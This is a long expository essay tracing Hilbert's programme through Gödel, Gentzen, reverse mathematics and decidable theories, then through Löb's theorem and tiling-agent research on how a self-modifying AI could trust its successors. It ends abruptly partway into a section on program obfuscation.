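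Hilbert proposed the programme in 1921, when L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl were attacking ordinary mathematics for treating infinite collections as finished objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, his answer began with reasoning about finite strings of strokes, such as 11 and 111, which he thought was beyond doubt. Anyone can see that joining these two gives the same string in either order. Hilbert called such reasoning finitary. It includes calculation and simple forms of induction, but does not assume a completed infinity. A formal proof is also a finite string of symbols, even if the symbols describe infinite sets. So the claim that no proof ends in 0 = 1 is about finite strings, and Hilbert thought finitary reasoning could establish it.

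A finitary consistency proof would also have justified some theorems proved with infinite sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) recounts Hilbert's own example, Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose somebody proves it in a formal system that uses infinite sets. If the theorem were false, four numbers would refute it, and the system would contain the calculation that checks them as well as the proof of the theorem, which is a contradiction. A finitary proof that the system has no contradictions therefore rules out any such numbers, so even someone who doesn't believe in infinite sets has to accept the theorem.

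In 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved arithmetic consistent, and that the proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, lacked only one elementary lemma. Both claims were wrong, but as late as April 1931 Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays wrote to Gödel that he had repeatedly gone through Ackermann's proof and thought it correct. Von Neumann then found a counterexample to its method.

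### What each incompleteness theorem blocks

In 1930 Gödel set out to advance Hilbert's programme by proving analysis consistent, assuming the truth of arithmetic. He discovered incompleteness while working on this proof.

The first theorem covers any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, a calculation inside the system could verify it, and the system would then also prove not-G. So a consistent system contains no proof of G, and G is true. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of G that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Adding G as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has an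 unprovable sentence of its own.

The second theorem comes from running this argument inside the system. "If the system is consistent, G has no proof" is elementary enough to be a theorem of the system, at least when the system includes a little more arithmetic. A proof of consistency inside the system would then yield a proof of G, which is impossible. (Löb's theorem, a later generalisation, concerns which statements about its own proofs such a system can prove.)

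Hilbert had assumed that the standard axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical question, and Gödel's first theorem refutes that. Craig Smorynski argued in 1977 that the theorem also defeats Hilbert's deeper aim of showing that infinite methods are only a convenient way to reach finitary results. He reasoned that G makes sense in finitary terms but takes infinite methods to prove. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert only needed infinite methods never to conflict with finitary ones.

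The second theorem rules out a finitary consistency proof for a system only if all finitary reasoning fits inside that system. Gödel left open in 1931 whether it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have almost universally accepted since about 1934 that the finitary methods in use before Gödel fit inside Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of addition and multiplication with unrestricted induction. Detlefsen disputed whether Gödel's formula is the only fair way to express consistency. Some alternative formulas are provable, but they depend on unusual notions of proof that Hilbert would probably have rejected.

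### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gerhard Gentzen kept the goal of proving all of arithmetic consistent but relaxed the standard of proof. His 1936 consistency proof for Peano arithmetic adds one principle to finitary reasoning, induction up to the ordinal ε₀.

Ordinals continue counting past the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. ε₀ is the first ordinal larger than all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name built from sums and powers of ω, and a simple calculation determines which of two named ordinals is smaller. Crucially, every descending sequence of ordinals ends. A sequence that starts at ω, for example, must next drop to a finite number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

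A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows how much this principle can do. Write 4 as 2², change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. The result is 26. Write 26 using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue in the same way. Replacing the base by ω at each stage gives an ordinal:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
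| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, but the ordinals fall at every step, so the sequence must eventually reach 0. The same holds for any starting number if one also writes the exponents in the current base. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

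Gentzen did something similar with proofs. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to any supposed proof of a contradiction, and described a mechanical procedure that turns that proof into another with a smaller ordinal. If one such proof existed, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so there is no proof of a contradiction.

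Gentzen's proof uses induction to defend a theory of induction, but it isn't circular, because it never relies on the unrestricted induction he was defending. Peano arithmetic allows induction on every formula in its language, including formulas about all numbers that no calculation can check. Gentzen used induction only for primitive recursive properties, roughly those that a program can check using loops with bounds fixed in advance. His induction runs along a much longer ordering, but it applies to much simpler properties, and the rest of the proof is finitary. In 1943 he also showed that Peano arithmetic already yields induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, so, measured by the length of the ordering, he had added as little as he could.

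But a proof can avoid circularity and still not persuade a sceptic. Gentzen called his principle of induction up to ε₀ "indisputable", and Gaisi Takeuti later defended it with thought experiments about concrete descending sequences. Hilbert had wanted methods that needed no such defence, and someone who seriously doubted Peano arithmetic could well doubt Gentzen's principle too.

Gentzen's measure led to ordinal analysis, in which logicians look for the ordinal that marks the strength of each theory. He hoped to prove the consistency of analysis in the same way, and wrote in 1938 that this proof, the most important of the consistency proofs, was "still outstanding". For stronger theories it is harder to argue constructively that the descents end, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophical significance of such results is increasingly questionable.

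Gentzen's tools have spread further. To study proofs as objects, he invented the sequent calculus and natural deduction, which follows the way mathematicians make and discharge assumptions. In the sequent calculus, a "cut" is a step that uses a lemma which then disappears from the conclusion. Gentzen showed that every cut can be removed from a proof in pure logic. The resulting proof contains only formulas that are parts of its conclusion, and since a bare contradiction has no parts, it has no proof. In the worst case, removing the cuts makes the proof's length grow like a tower of exponentials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory* traces both systems to their connections with computer science.

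### How much mathematics a weak theory can justify

In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen both showed how to translate Peano arithmetic into the version that Brouwer's followers accepted, which has the same axioms but a more restrictive logic. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has the property" with "not every x lacks it". It turns any contradiction in ordinary arithmetic into a contradiction in the restricted version, so anyone who trusts the restricted version has to accept that the ordinary one is consistent. The translation showed that Brouwer's methods were stronger than Hilbert's finitary ones, though logicians had assumed the two were equivalent.

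This is a relative result, and logicians in the relativised programmes look for more of them. A theory T reduces to a theory S, for some class of statements, if S proves every statement in the class that T proves, and this fact has a finitary proof. Hilbert had in effect wanted to reduce all of mathematics to finitary mathematics. Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman asked which parts reduce to which weaker theories, and allowed the weaker theory to go beyond the finitary. Feferman's *Hilbert's program relativized; Proof-theoretical and foundational reductions* (1988) surveys the results and describes its aims as "going beyond those advanced by Hilbert".

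Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson's reverse mathematics stays closer to the original aim. It classifies theorems by the axioms needed to prove them, and so can determine how much of mathematics reduces to the finitary. The main example is the theory WKL₀. Its characteristic axiom is that every infinite tree in which each point has at most two successors has an infinite path. This is an assumption about the infinite, and it is strong enough to prove the Hahn-Banach theorem, a basic result of functional analysis. Yet if WKL₀ proves a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that", followed by something a calculation can check, then primitive recursive arithmetic, a very weak theory, proves it too. The statement that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form, so a proof of it in WKL₀ would guarantee that there is also a proof without infinite sets.

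In the 1999 mailing-list post *Hilbert's program and RCF*, Simpson called this the most significant progress so far towards realising Hilbert's programme. The reduction still serves Hilbert's reason for wanting consistency proofs, as in the Fermat example, but it doesn't cover all of mathematics. How much is lost is partly an empirical matter, and it turned out to be less than people expected. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that one can develop most of classical analysis in theories that prove no more about the whole numbers than Peano arithmetic or fragments of it. Feferman used related results to argue against the view that science forces us to believe in the more extravagant infinite sets.

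Some of what remains outside is fairly ordinary mathematics. Kruskal's theorem is about finite trees, but Friedman showed that it is unprovable even in theories much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Logicians also dispute whether finitary reasoning coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic, as William Tait argued. Charles Parsons thought that it doesn't even include exponentiation in general, while on Kreisel's analysis it includes everything provable in Peano arithmetic. If Parsons is right, WKL₀ reduces to a theory that doesn't meet Hilbert's standard.

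### Theories that escape Gödel's theorems

A third group of results achieves the original goal in a smaller domain. In 1929, before Gödel's theorems, Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, meaning that its axioms prove or refute every statement in its language and a mechanical procedure determines which. One such statement is that every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y. Thoralf Skolem did the same for multiplication without addition in 1930.

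The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these theories very weak. Presburger's language can't express that a number is prime, for example, because that requires multiplying two unknowns. Gödel's coding of proofs needs both addition and multiplication, so leaving out multiplication makes the theory decidable but also excludes most of number theory.

In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a less obvious exception. The elementary theory of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication, yet it is complete and decidable, as is elementary Euclidean geometry. The difference is that its variables range over real numbers instead of whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number solutions. Tarski's method can determine whether any polynomial equation has real solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis,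 Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no general method can do the same for whole-number solutions.

So the theory of real numbers is in this respect easier than the theory of whole numbers, although it seems to involve a larger infinity. Someone who read Gödel's theorems as a general warning against complete theories would probably not have looked for Tarski's result. Logicians then asked exactly where decidability stops, and the answer for polynomial equations also settled another of Hilbert's problems, the tenth on his 1900 list.

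Jacques Herbrand restricted arithmetic differently. He kept both addition and multiplication but allowed induction only on formulas without quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"). He proved this theory consistent by methods that met Hilbert's standard. In December 1933 Gödel still considered this the strongest result anyone had reached in pursuit of the finitary programme.

### Partial successes or a change of subject

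Logicians disagreed about what remained of the programme almost as soon as Gödel's results appeared. *In the Shadow of Incompleteness*, a chapter on Hilbert and Gentzen, reports that von Neumann and Herbrand thought the theorems undermined the programme, while Gödel and Bernays saw room for proof theory to develop. Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, credits the programme with "many partial successes" and regards the work that followed Gentzen as a direct continuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?* is more guarded, noting that some people think the relativised versions depart too radically from the original.

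Hilbert wanted to justify the infinite by finite means, but from the 1950s Kurt Schütte and others analysed arithmetic with proofs that have infinitely many steps. Feferman lectured on how finitary proof theory had become infinitary, and Rathjen returns to this puzzle in *Relating Theories*. Logicians can formalise much of this work in finitary terms afterwards, but it is hard to present to a sceptic as a way of avoiding infinity. Kripke (2022), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, raises a different problem for the original programme. He argues that the Hilbert school's own method of proving consistency leads to a Gödel-style contradiction. If so, the programme would have failed even without Gödel's coding.

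The label fits some of the results better than others. Herbrand's theorem and the reduction of WKL₀ are literally partial successes, because they meet Hilbert's standard (on Tait's account) for part of the mathematics he cared about. Presburger's and Tarski's theorems also achieve something Hilbert wanted, though for theories that few people doubted. Gentzen's proof covers all of arithmetic, which few mathematicians needed a proof to trust. It also replaces Hilbert's standard, so whether it counts depends on how evident one finds induction up to ε₀.

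Gentzen's work may have had the widest use of all. He began looking for a consistency proof of arithmetic in late 1931, months after Gödel's paper came out, and developed natural deduction and the sequent calculus during that search. His goal was already known to be impossible in its original form, and judging his results strictly by how much of Hilbert's purpose survived would have undervalued them.

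## Löb's theorem and the search for agents that trust their successors

Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent by using a principle that arithmetic lacks. An AI checking its own reasoning could likewise add a stronger principle, but it would then be relying on that principle and would have to check it too. This matters in practice if the AI can rewrite its own program or build another AI to replace it, because engineers who have made the first version safe also want every later version to be safe.

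In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another when, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their later selves, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

An agent can easily trust its successor if it can work out everything the successor will do. But people usually want a successor because it will be more capable, and a weak chess player can't predict a strong one's moves. The first agent therefore has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and made it a requirement for any theory of tiling.

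### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and let □φ be the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. Anyone who trusts T will accept "if □φ, then φ" for every statement φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T proves "if □φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ itself.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1.

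Löb's proof relies on two elementary facts, both of which T can itself prove. If a statement has a proof, then a calculation can verify that proof, so the statement that it has a proof also has one. And if both A and "if A, then B" have proofs, B has one too. Gödel's coding supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ". Assume that T proves "if □φ, then φ", and reason inside T:

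1. If ψ has a proof, so does "if □ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, so does □ψ. Together with step 1, this means that φ has a proof.
3. So □ψ implies □φ. By assumption □φ implies φ, and therefore □ψ implies φ.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to ψ. T has now proved ψ, so it also proves □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

The theorem also answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a counterpart to Gödel's G. Henkin's sentence, H, is true exactly when it does have a proof, and he asked whether it is provable. A proof of H would make H true, so "If □H, then H" holds trivially, and by Löb's theorem H has a proof.

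### Why an agent cannot approve its own kind

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, considered an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some theory T, that the action meets its goal, such as safety. Before building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't predict the successor's action b, but it knows that the successor will take b only if T proves that b is safe.

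The agent then has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference only for actions that T already proves safe. So the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which it can't do according to the Vingean principle.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, uses a simpler example. Someone asks a program whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. A program is "good" if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it takes the chocolate. Payor's first program takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof that for every Y, if T proves Y is good, then Y is good. But one possible Y refuses the chocolate, so it isn't good. For that Y, the statement implies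 that T doesn't prove a certain falsehood, and therefore that T is consistent. So the program can't accept its own copy unless T is inconsistent.

The copy would have been fine, as anyone who trusts T can see from outside, but the program has only T to reason with. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on this obstacle as a search for agents that can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

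### Weaker theories and an unspecified number

The most direct remedy is to let each agent trust agents with slightly weaker theories. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred handovers, the agent in charge uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Extending the list through the infinite ordinals lets the first agent postpone this by as many generations as it likes, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the approvals still run out. Each new agent also reasons with a weaker theory than the last, which is the opposite of what people want from self-improvement.

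Benja Fallenstein's remedy, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory throughout. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under the added axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and T proves some statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. This is weaker than full self-trust, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The axioms are also safe to assume. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If κ is 1, they require only that what T proves is true when κ is 0, which follows because the axioms hold in that case. The same argument works for each larger value of κ.

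The agent now takes an action only if T proves that there will be no disaster in the next κ steps. Suppose the action is to hand over to a successor with the same rule. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. If κ is larger, the agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof of κ safe steps, and the axioms let it infer κ − 1 safe steps from this. The handover itself adds one more step, for a total of κ. So the agent can approve the successor, and the line of agents can continue indefinitely.

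However, the agent establishes safety only for an unspecified finite number of steps. An outsider can see that any number would do, but the agent can't prove that it will be safe forever. The agent can also conclude less from knowing that a proof exists than from finding the proof, because knowing that one exists only yields a conclusion about κ − 1.

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows why it is risky to ask for more than this. In the paradox, a line of agents, each in charge for one day, can fully trust each other's proofs and have the goal that somebody presses a button at some time. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed even if it does nothing today, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent had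 a proof that somebody would.

Fallenstein's parameter κ blocks this argument. An agent that delays would have to prove that somebody will press the button within κ steps. The proof has to hold even if κ is 0, which would require pressing the button now. A safety goal passes the same test because nothing can go wrong in zero steps.

Payor's own fix changes the definition of a good program but leaves the theory alone. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T *proves* that the successor is good in the same sense. To accept its own copy, Payor's second program only has to show that it accepts a successor when T proves the successor good, which is its rule. A commenter objected that this self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case the program would trust exact copies but not variants built on a different solution. The commenter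 withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

Payor notes that somebody had proposed the idea 13 years earlier and calls it brittle. The program still rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though such a successor is harmless if T is sound. The program also shows only that there will always be a proof. To conclude that the chocolate will always get eaten, someone outside has to trust the proofs.

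### A probabilistic truth predicate

Paul Christiano brought a different approach to a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't define truth for its own language, because it could then form a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is false. The four researchers replaced truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on tiling took place, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*.

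Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, the reflection condition requires:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The corner marks form a name for φ, so that other sentences can mention it. In words, if a probability lies strictly between two bounds, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. P therefore represents its own probabilities correctly to any desired precision, but never their exact values.

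That small error is needed to avoid a contradiction. Consider a sentence L that is true exactly when P(⌜L⌝) is below 1/2. If L had a probability below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to L. If L had a probability above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence probability 0 to L. L must therefore have probability 1/2, which is consistent. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that L's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower interval around 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to the claim that it is below 1/2. If the condition also covered exact values, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that L's probability is exactly 1/2. L would then have probability 0, which is a contradiction.

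To show that such a P exists, the researchers took an arbitrary assignment P and considered the set of all coherent assignments that assign probability 1 to the required statements about P. They needed a P that belongs to its own set. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, because the coherent assignments form a compact convex space and the set for each P is non-empty, is convex and changes suitably as P changes. The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. Yudkowsky noted this at the time, and Demski and colleagues add that nobody could feasibly compute such a system.

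It also has a subtler fault. Let G be true exactly when P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. If G's probability were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, a contradiction. So G has probability 1, which makes G false, and P assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself. P also assigns probability 1 to the claims that G's probability is greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. In the same way, an agent could be certain that somebody will press the button one day while giving every particular day a probability of zero. In 2014 Fallenstein showed how the procrastination paradox returns in probabilistic logic. The variant comes close to defining truth, but it doesn't provide an agent that people could build or fully rely on.

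### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues stopped requiring beliefs to be coherent from the start. They wanted to describe how to reason well about mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether those statements are true. Their model is a market in which a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability, while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

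*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit but never falls below some fixed amount, where "possible" means consistent with what the process has proved so far. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in claims that some far-off digit of π is a 7, and about a tenth of the claims turn out to be true. A simple trader that keeps selling these shares could make unlimited money, so the prices must move towards 10 cents.

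Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it considers more traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These prices are computable, unlike the probabilistic truth predicate.

*Logical Induction* (2016) lists self-trust among its market's properties. Roughly, conditional on its price for a sentence being above 0.9 on a later day, the market's present price for that sentence is at least about 0.9. The market therefore treats its later prices as better informed. The 0.9 cut-off has to be slightly blurred, because a sharp one would allow liar sentences. The price of "the market's theory T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols" also approaches 1 as the days go by, even if n grows very fast. The price of the claim that T has no such proof of any length,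 which T can't prove, settles below 1. Löb's theorem allows this kind of confidence, which is based on a good record rather than a proof.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, and Demski and colleagues point out that the early prices can be almost anything. Payor raises a related worry about grounding. As Payor understands the theorems, they ensure that bad or hostile distortions of the prices are finite in total, but one of those distortions could still affect the safety question people care about. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

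The market sets prices but does not choose actions, which is a serious gap if the aim is a theory of agents. An agent that bases its choices on the market learns a lot about the actions it usually takes and little about those it rarely takes, such as rewriting its own program. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's late-2024 call for people to join the work, there is only a "limited tiling result" for agents based on logical induction. Sam Eisenstat proved it for an agent that chooses between two actions at each turn. In the long run, the agent expects its own choices over some fixed number of turns to do at least as well as any efficiently computable plan.

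The number c can't simply grow with time. The proof requires the agent to judge its best action accurately after each of the 2^c ways the last c turns might have gone, and that number doubles with each extra turn. The agent must also be able to calculate the rival plan in advance. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor too clever for the agent to predict, which is the case the Vingean principle addresses.

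### Löb's theorem as a tool for cooperation

Some of the same researchers found that Löb's theorem could also help agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play once and know nothing about each other, both should defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how this changes when the players are programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest idea is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but changing a single character in one copy prevents cooperation.

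Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it also seems consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect. To see why they cooperate, let φ be the statement that both cooperate, and let □φ mean that φ has a proof. If φ has a proof, then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and φ is true. This proves "if □φ, then φ", so by Löb's theorem φ has a proof, and the two FairBots cooperate.

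The proof doesn't depend on the two programs being identical, so FairBots written in different ways also cooperate. As long as T is sound, nobody can exploit a FairBot, since it cooperates only when its opponent will. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could defect without losing that program's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects in that case and still cooperates with FairBot. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

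FairBot can't be run as a program because its search for proofs has no limit. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Here □ₖ means "has a proof of length at most k", and φ[k] is a statement about the number k. If the theory proves that □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k] for every k above some threshold, then there is another threshold above which φ[k] has a proof of length at most k. Critch's version of FairBot, DupocBot(k), defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation within the limit k. For all large enough k, two copies of it cooperate. One might have expected both to reach the limit without finding a proof, because the claim they are trying to prove is true only if the search succeeds.

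This theorem is about programs that search for formal proofs about one another, which trained neural networks don't do. In a rival method that doesn't use Löb's theorem, each program runs the other's code and responds to what it does. With a small probability, a program instead acts without running the other's code, so two programs simulating each other eventually stop. *Math for AI safety* reports that supporters of this method consider it more robust and "less mind-bending".

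Payor found another way to avoid Löb's theorem. The programs in a group cooperate when they can prove that the others would cooperate if they did. To make this precise, let x be the statement that everyone cooperates, and let each program cooperate if T proves "if □x, then x". By design, then, □(if □x, then x) implies x. The rest takes three steps:

1. The statement x trivially implies "if □x, then x". So if x has a proof, "if □x, then x" has one too.
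2. By the design of the programs, it follows that □x implies x.
3. T has now proved "if □x, then x", so it also proves that this statement has a proof. By the design of the programs, x follows.

The general result is called Payor's Lemma. Its proof doesn't need the self-referential sentence ψ, and Demski hopes it will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

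In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that weighs probabilities and utilities without requiring proof doesn't face the original obstacle. But he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, and some of these agents plainly wouldn't.

In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. It can foresee this, so it would prefer to rewrite itself before the toss, a failure of self-trust that has nothing to do with incompleteness.

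Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent avoids this problem by choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues sketched the first published tiling theorems for this theory. Their simplest result covers agents that choose their whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. If an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, a policy that includes self-modification is no better than one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in advance in a single calculation, and no agent has to trust another.

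An earlier version of Dai's theory chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can make the agent fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice this time too. Because this reasoning can leave it with $5 instead of $10, the agent might well want to rewrite itself.

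The most ambitious theorem concerns agents of this second type. The agent knows that its later choice will maximise expected utility but not which action it will choose, and it still sees no advantage in modifying itself. Two of the theorem's five assumptions are especially strong. The first is that a self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The second is that the agent must know how valuable its later choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

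*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second of these assumptions. It allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that the agent then expects to gain at most ε from modifying itself, so the error does not grow through the proof. Making ε shrink as the agent learns requires further conditions on the agent or its environment, so part of the difficulty now lies in meeting those conditions.

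In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as "an incremental improvement". The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In the follow-up, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

### Whether the first problem was solved

Fallenstein's parameter and Payor's redefinition are partial solutions to the logical problem. Both allow an agent that acts only on proofs to approve a successor with the same theory, for some goals and with some odd restrictions. But in a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Demski's reasons are that probabilistic results look strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that trying to prove every action safe seems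 a worse plan than proving that a system as a whole has some safety properties. Demski still expects something like Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation.

Payor disagrees, at least in part, arguing that whatever works with probabilities can probably also work in logic, but that some pieces are missing. On this view, the Löbian difficulties arise because formal systems don't properly account for self-knowledge, and researchers should repair those systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pragmatic. It accepts that a self-improving system can't fully certify its successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

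The evidence fits "replaced" better than "solved" or "dissolved". Dropping the requirement of proof did not make self-trust easy to derive, as it should have if that requirement had been the whole problem. The best theorem for probabilistic agents assumes that the agent already knows how good its future choices will be, which is a large part of what a theory of self-trust was supposed to explain. The change did help, because the new assumptions can be weakened gradually, as the work on ε shows, whereas full self-trust in logic leads to a contradiction. Logical induction and the cooperation theorems also interest people who have no plans for a self-modifying AI.

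Few researchers have kept working on that weakening. In late 2024, Demski knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on tiling. Demski's focus has since changed again. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, explains that Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants a model closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and is meant to address when the first should trust the second.

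## Program obfuscation: a weaker definition that replaced an impossible one

Researchers on tiling lost interest in proof-based trust without showing that it was useless. In 2001, by contrast, a group of cryptographers proved that the definition of program obfuscation everyone wanted was unattainable. They also proposed a weaker definition that they did not know how to achieve or use, which later became one of the most productive ideas in cryptography.

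An obfuscator is a compiler that turns a program into another that behaves the same way but has unintelligible code. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone on holiday who wants a colleague to read only the encrypted emails about one urgent project. The person on holiday could write a program that contains the secret key, decrypts a message and displays it only if it mentions the project. A good obfuscator would let them share this program without revealing the key.

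The idea of program obfuscation is as old as public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed such systems in 1976, they suggested making one by scrambling an ordinary cipher's encryption program until nobody could extract its key.

### Virtual black boxes

In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, set three requirements for an obfuscator O. The program O(P) must compute the same function as P, and it may be only polynomially larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", which means that having its code is no more informative than being able to run it. Formally, for every efficient attacker A that gives a yes-or-no answer, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only choose inputs for P and see the outputs,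 such that

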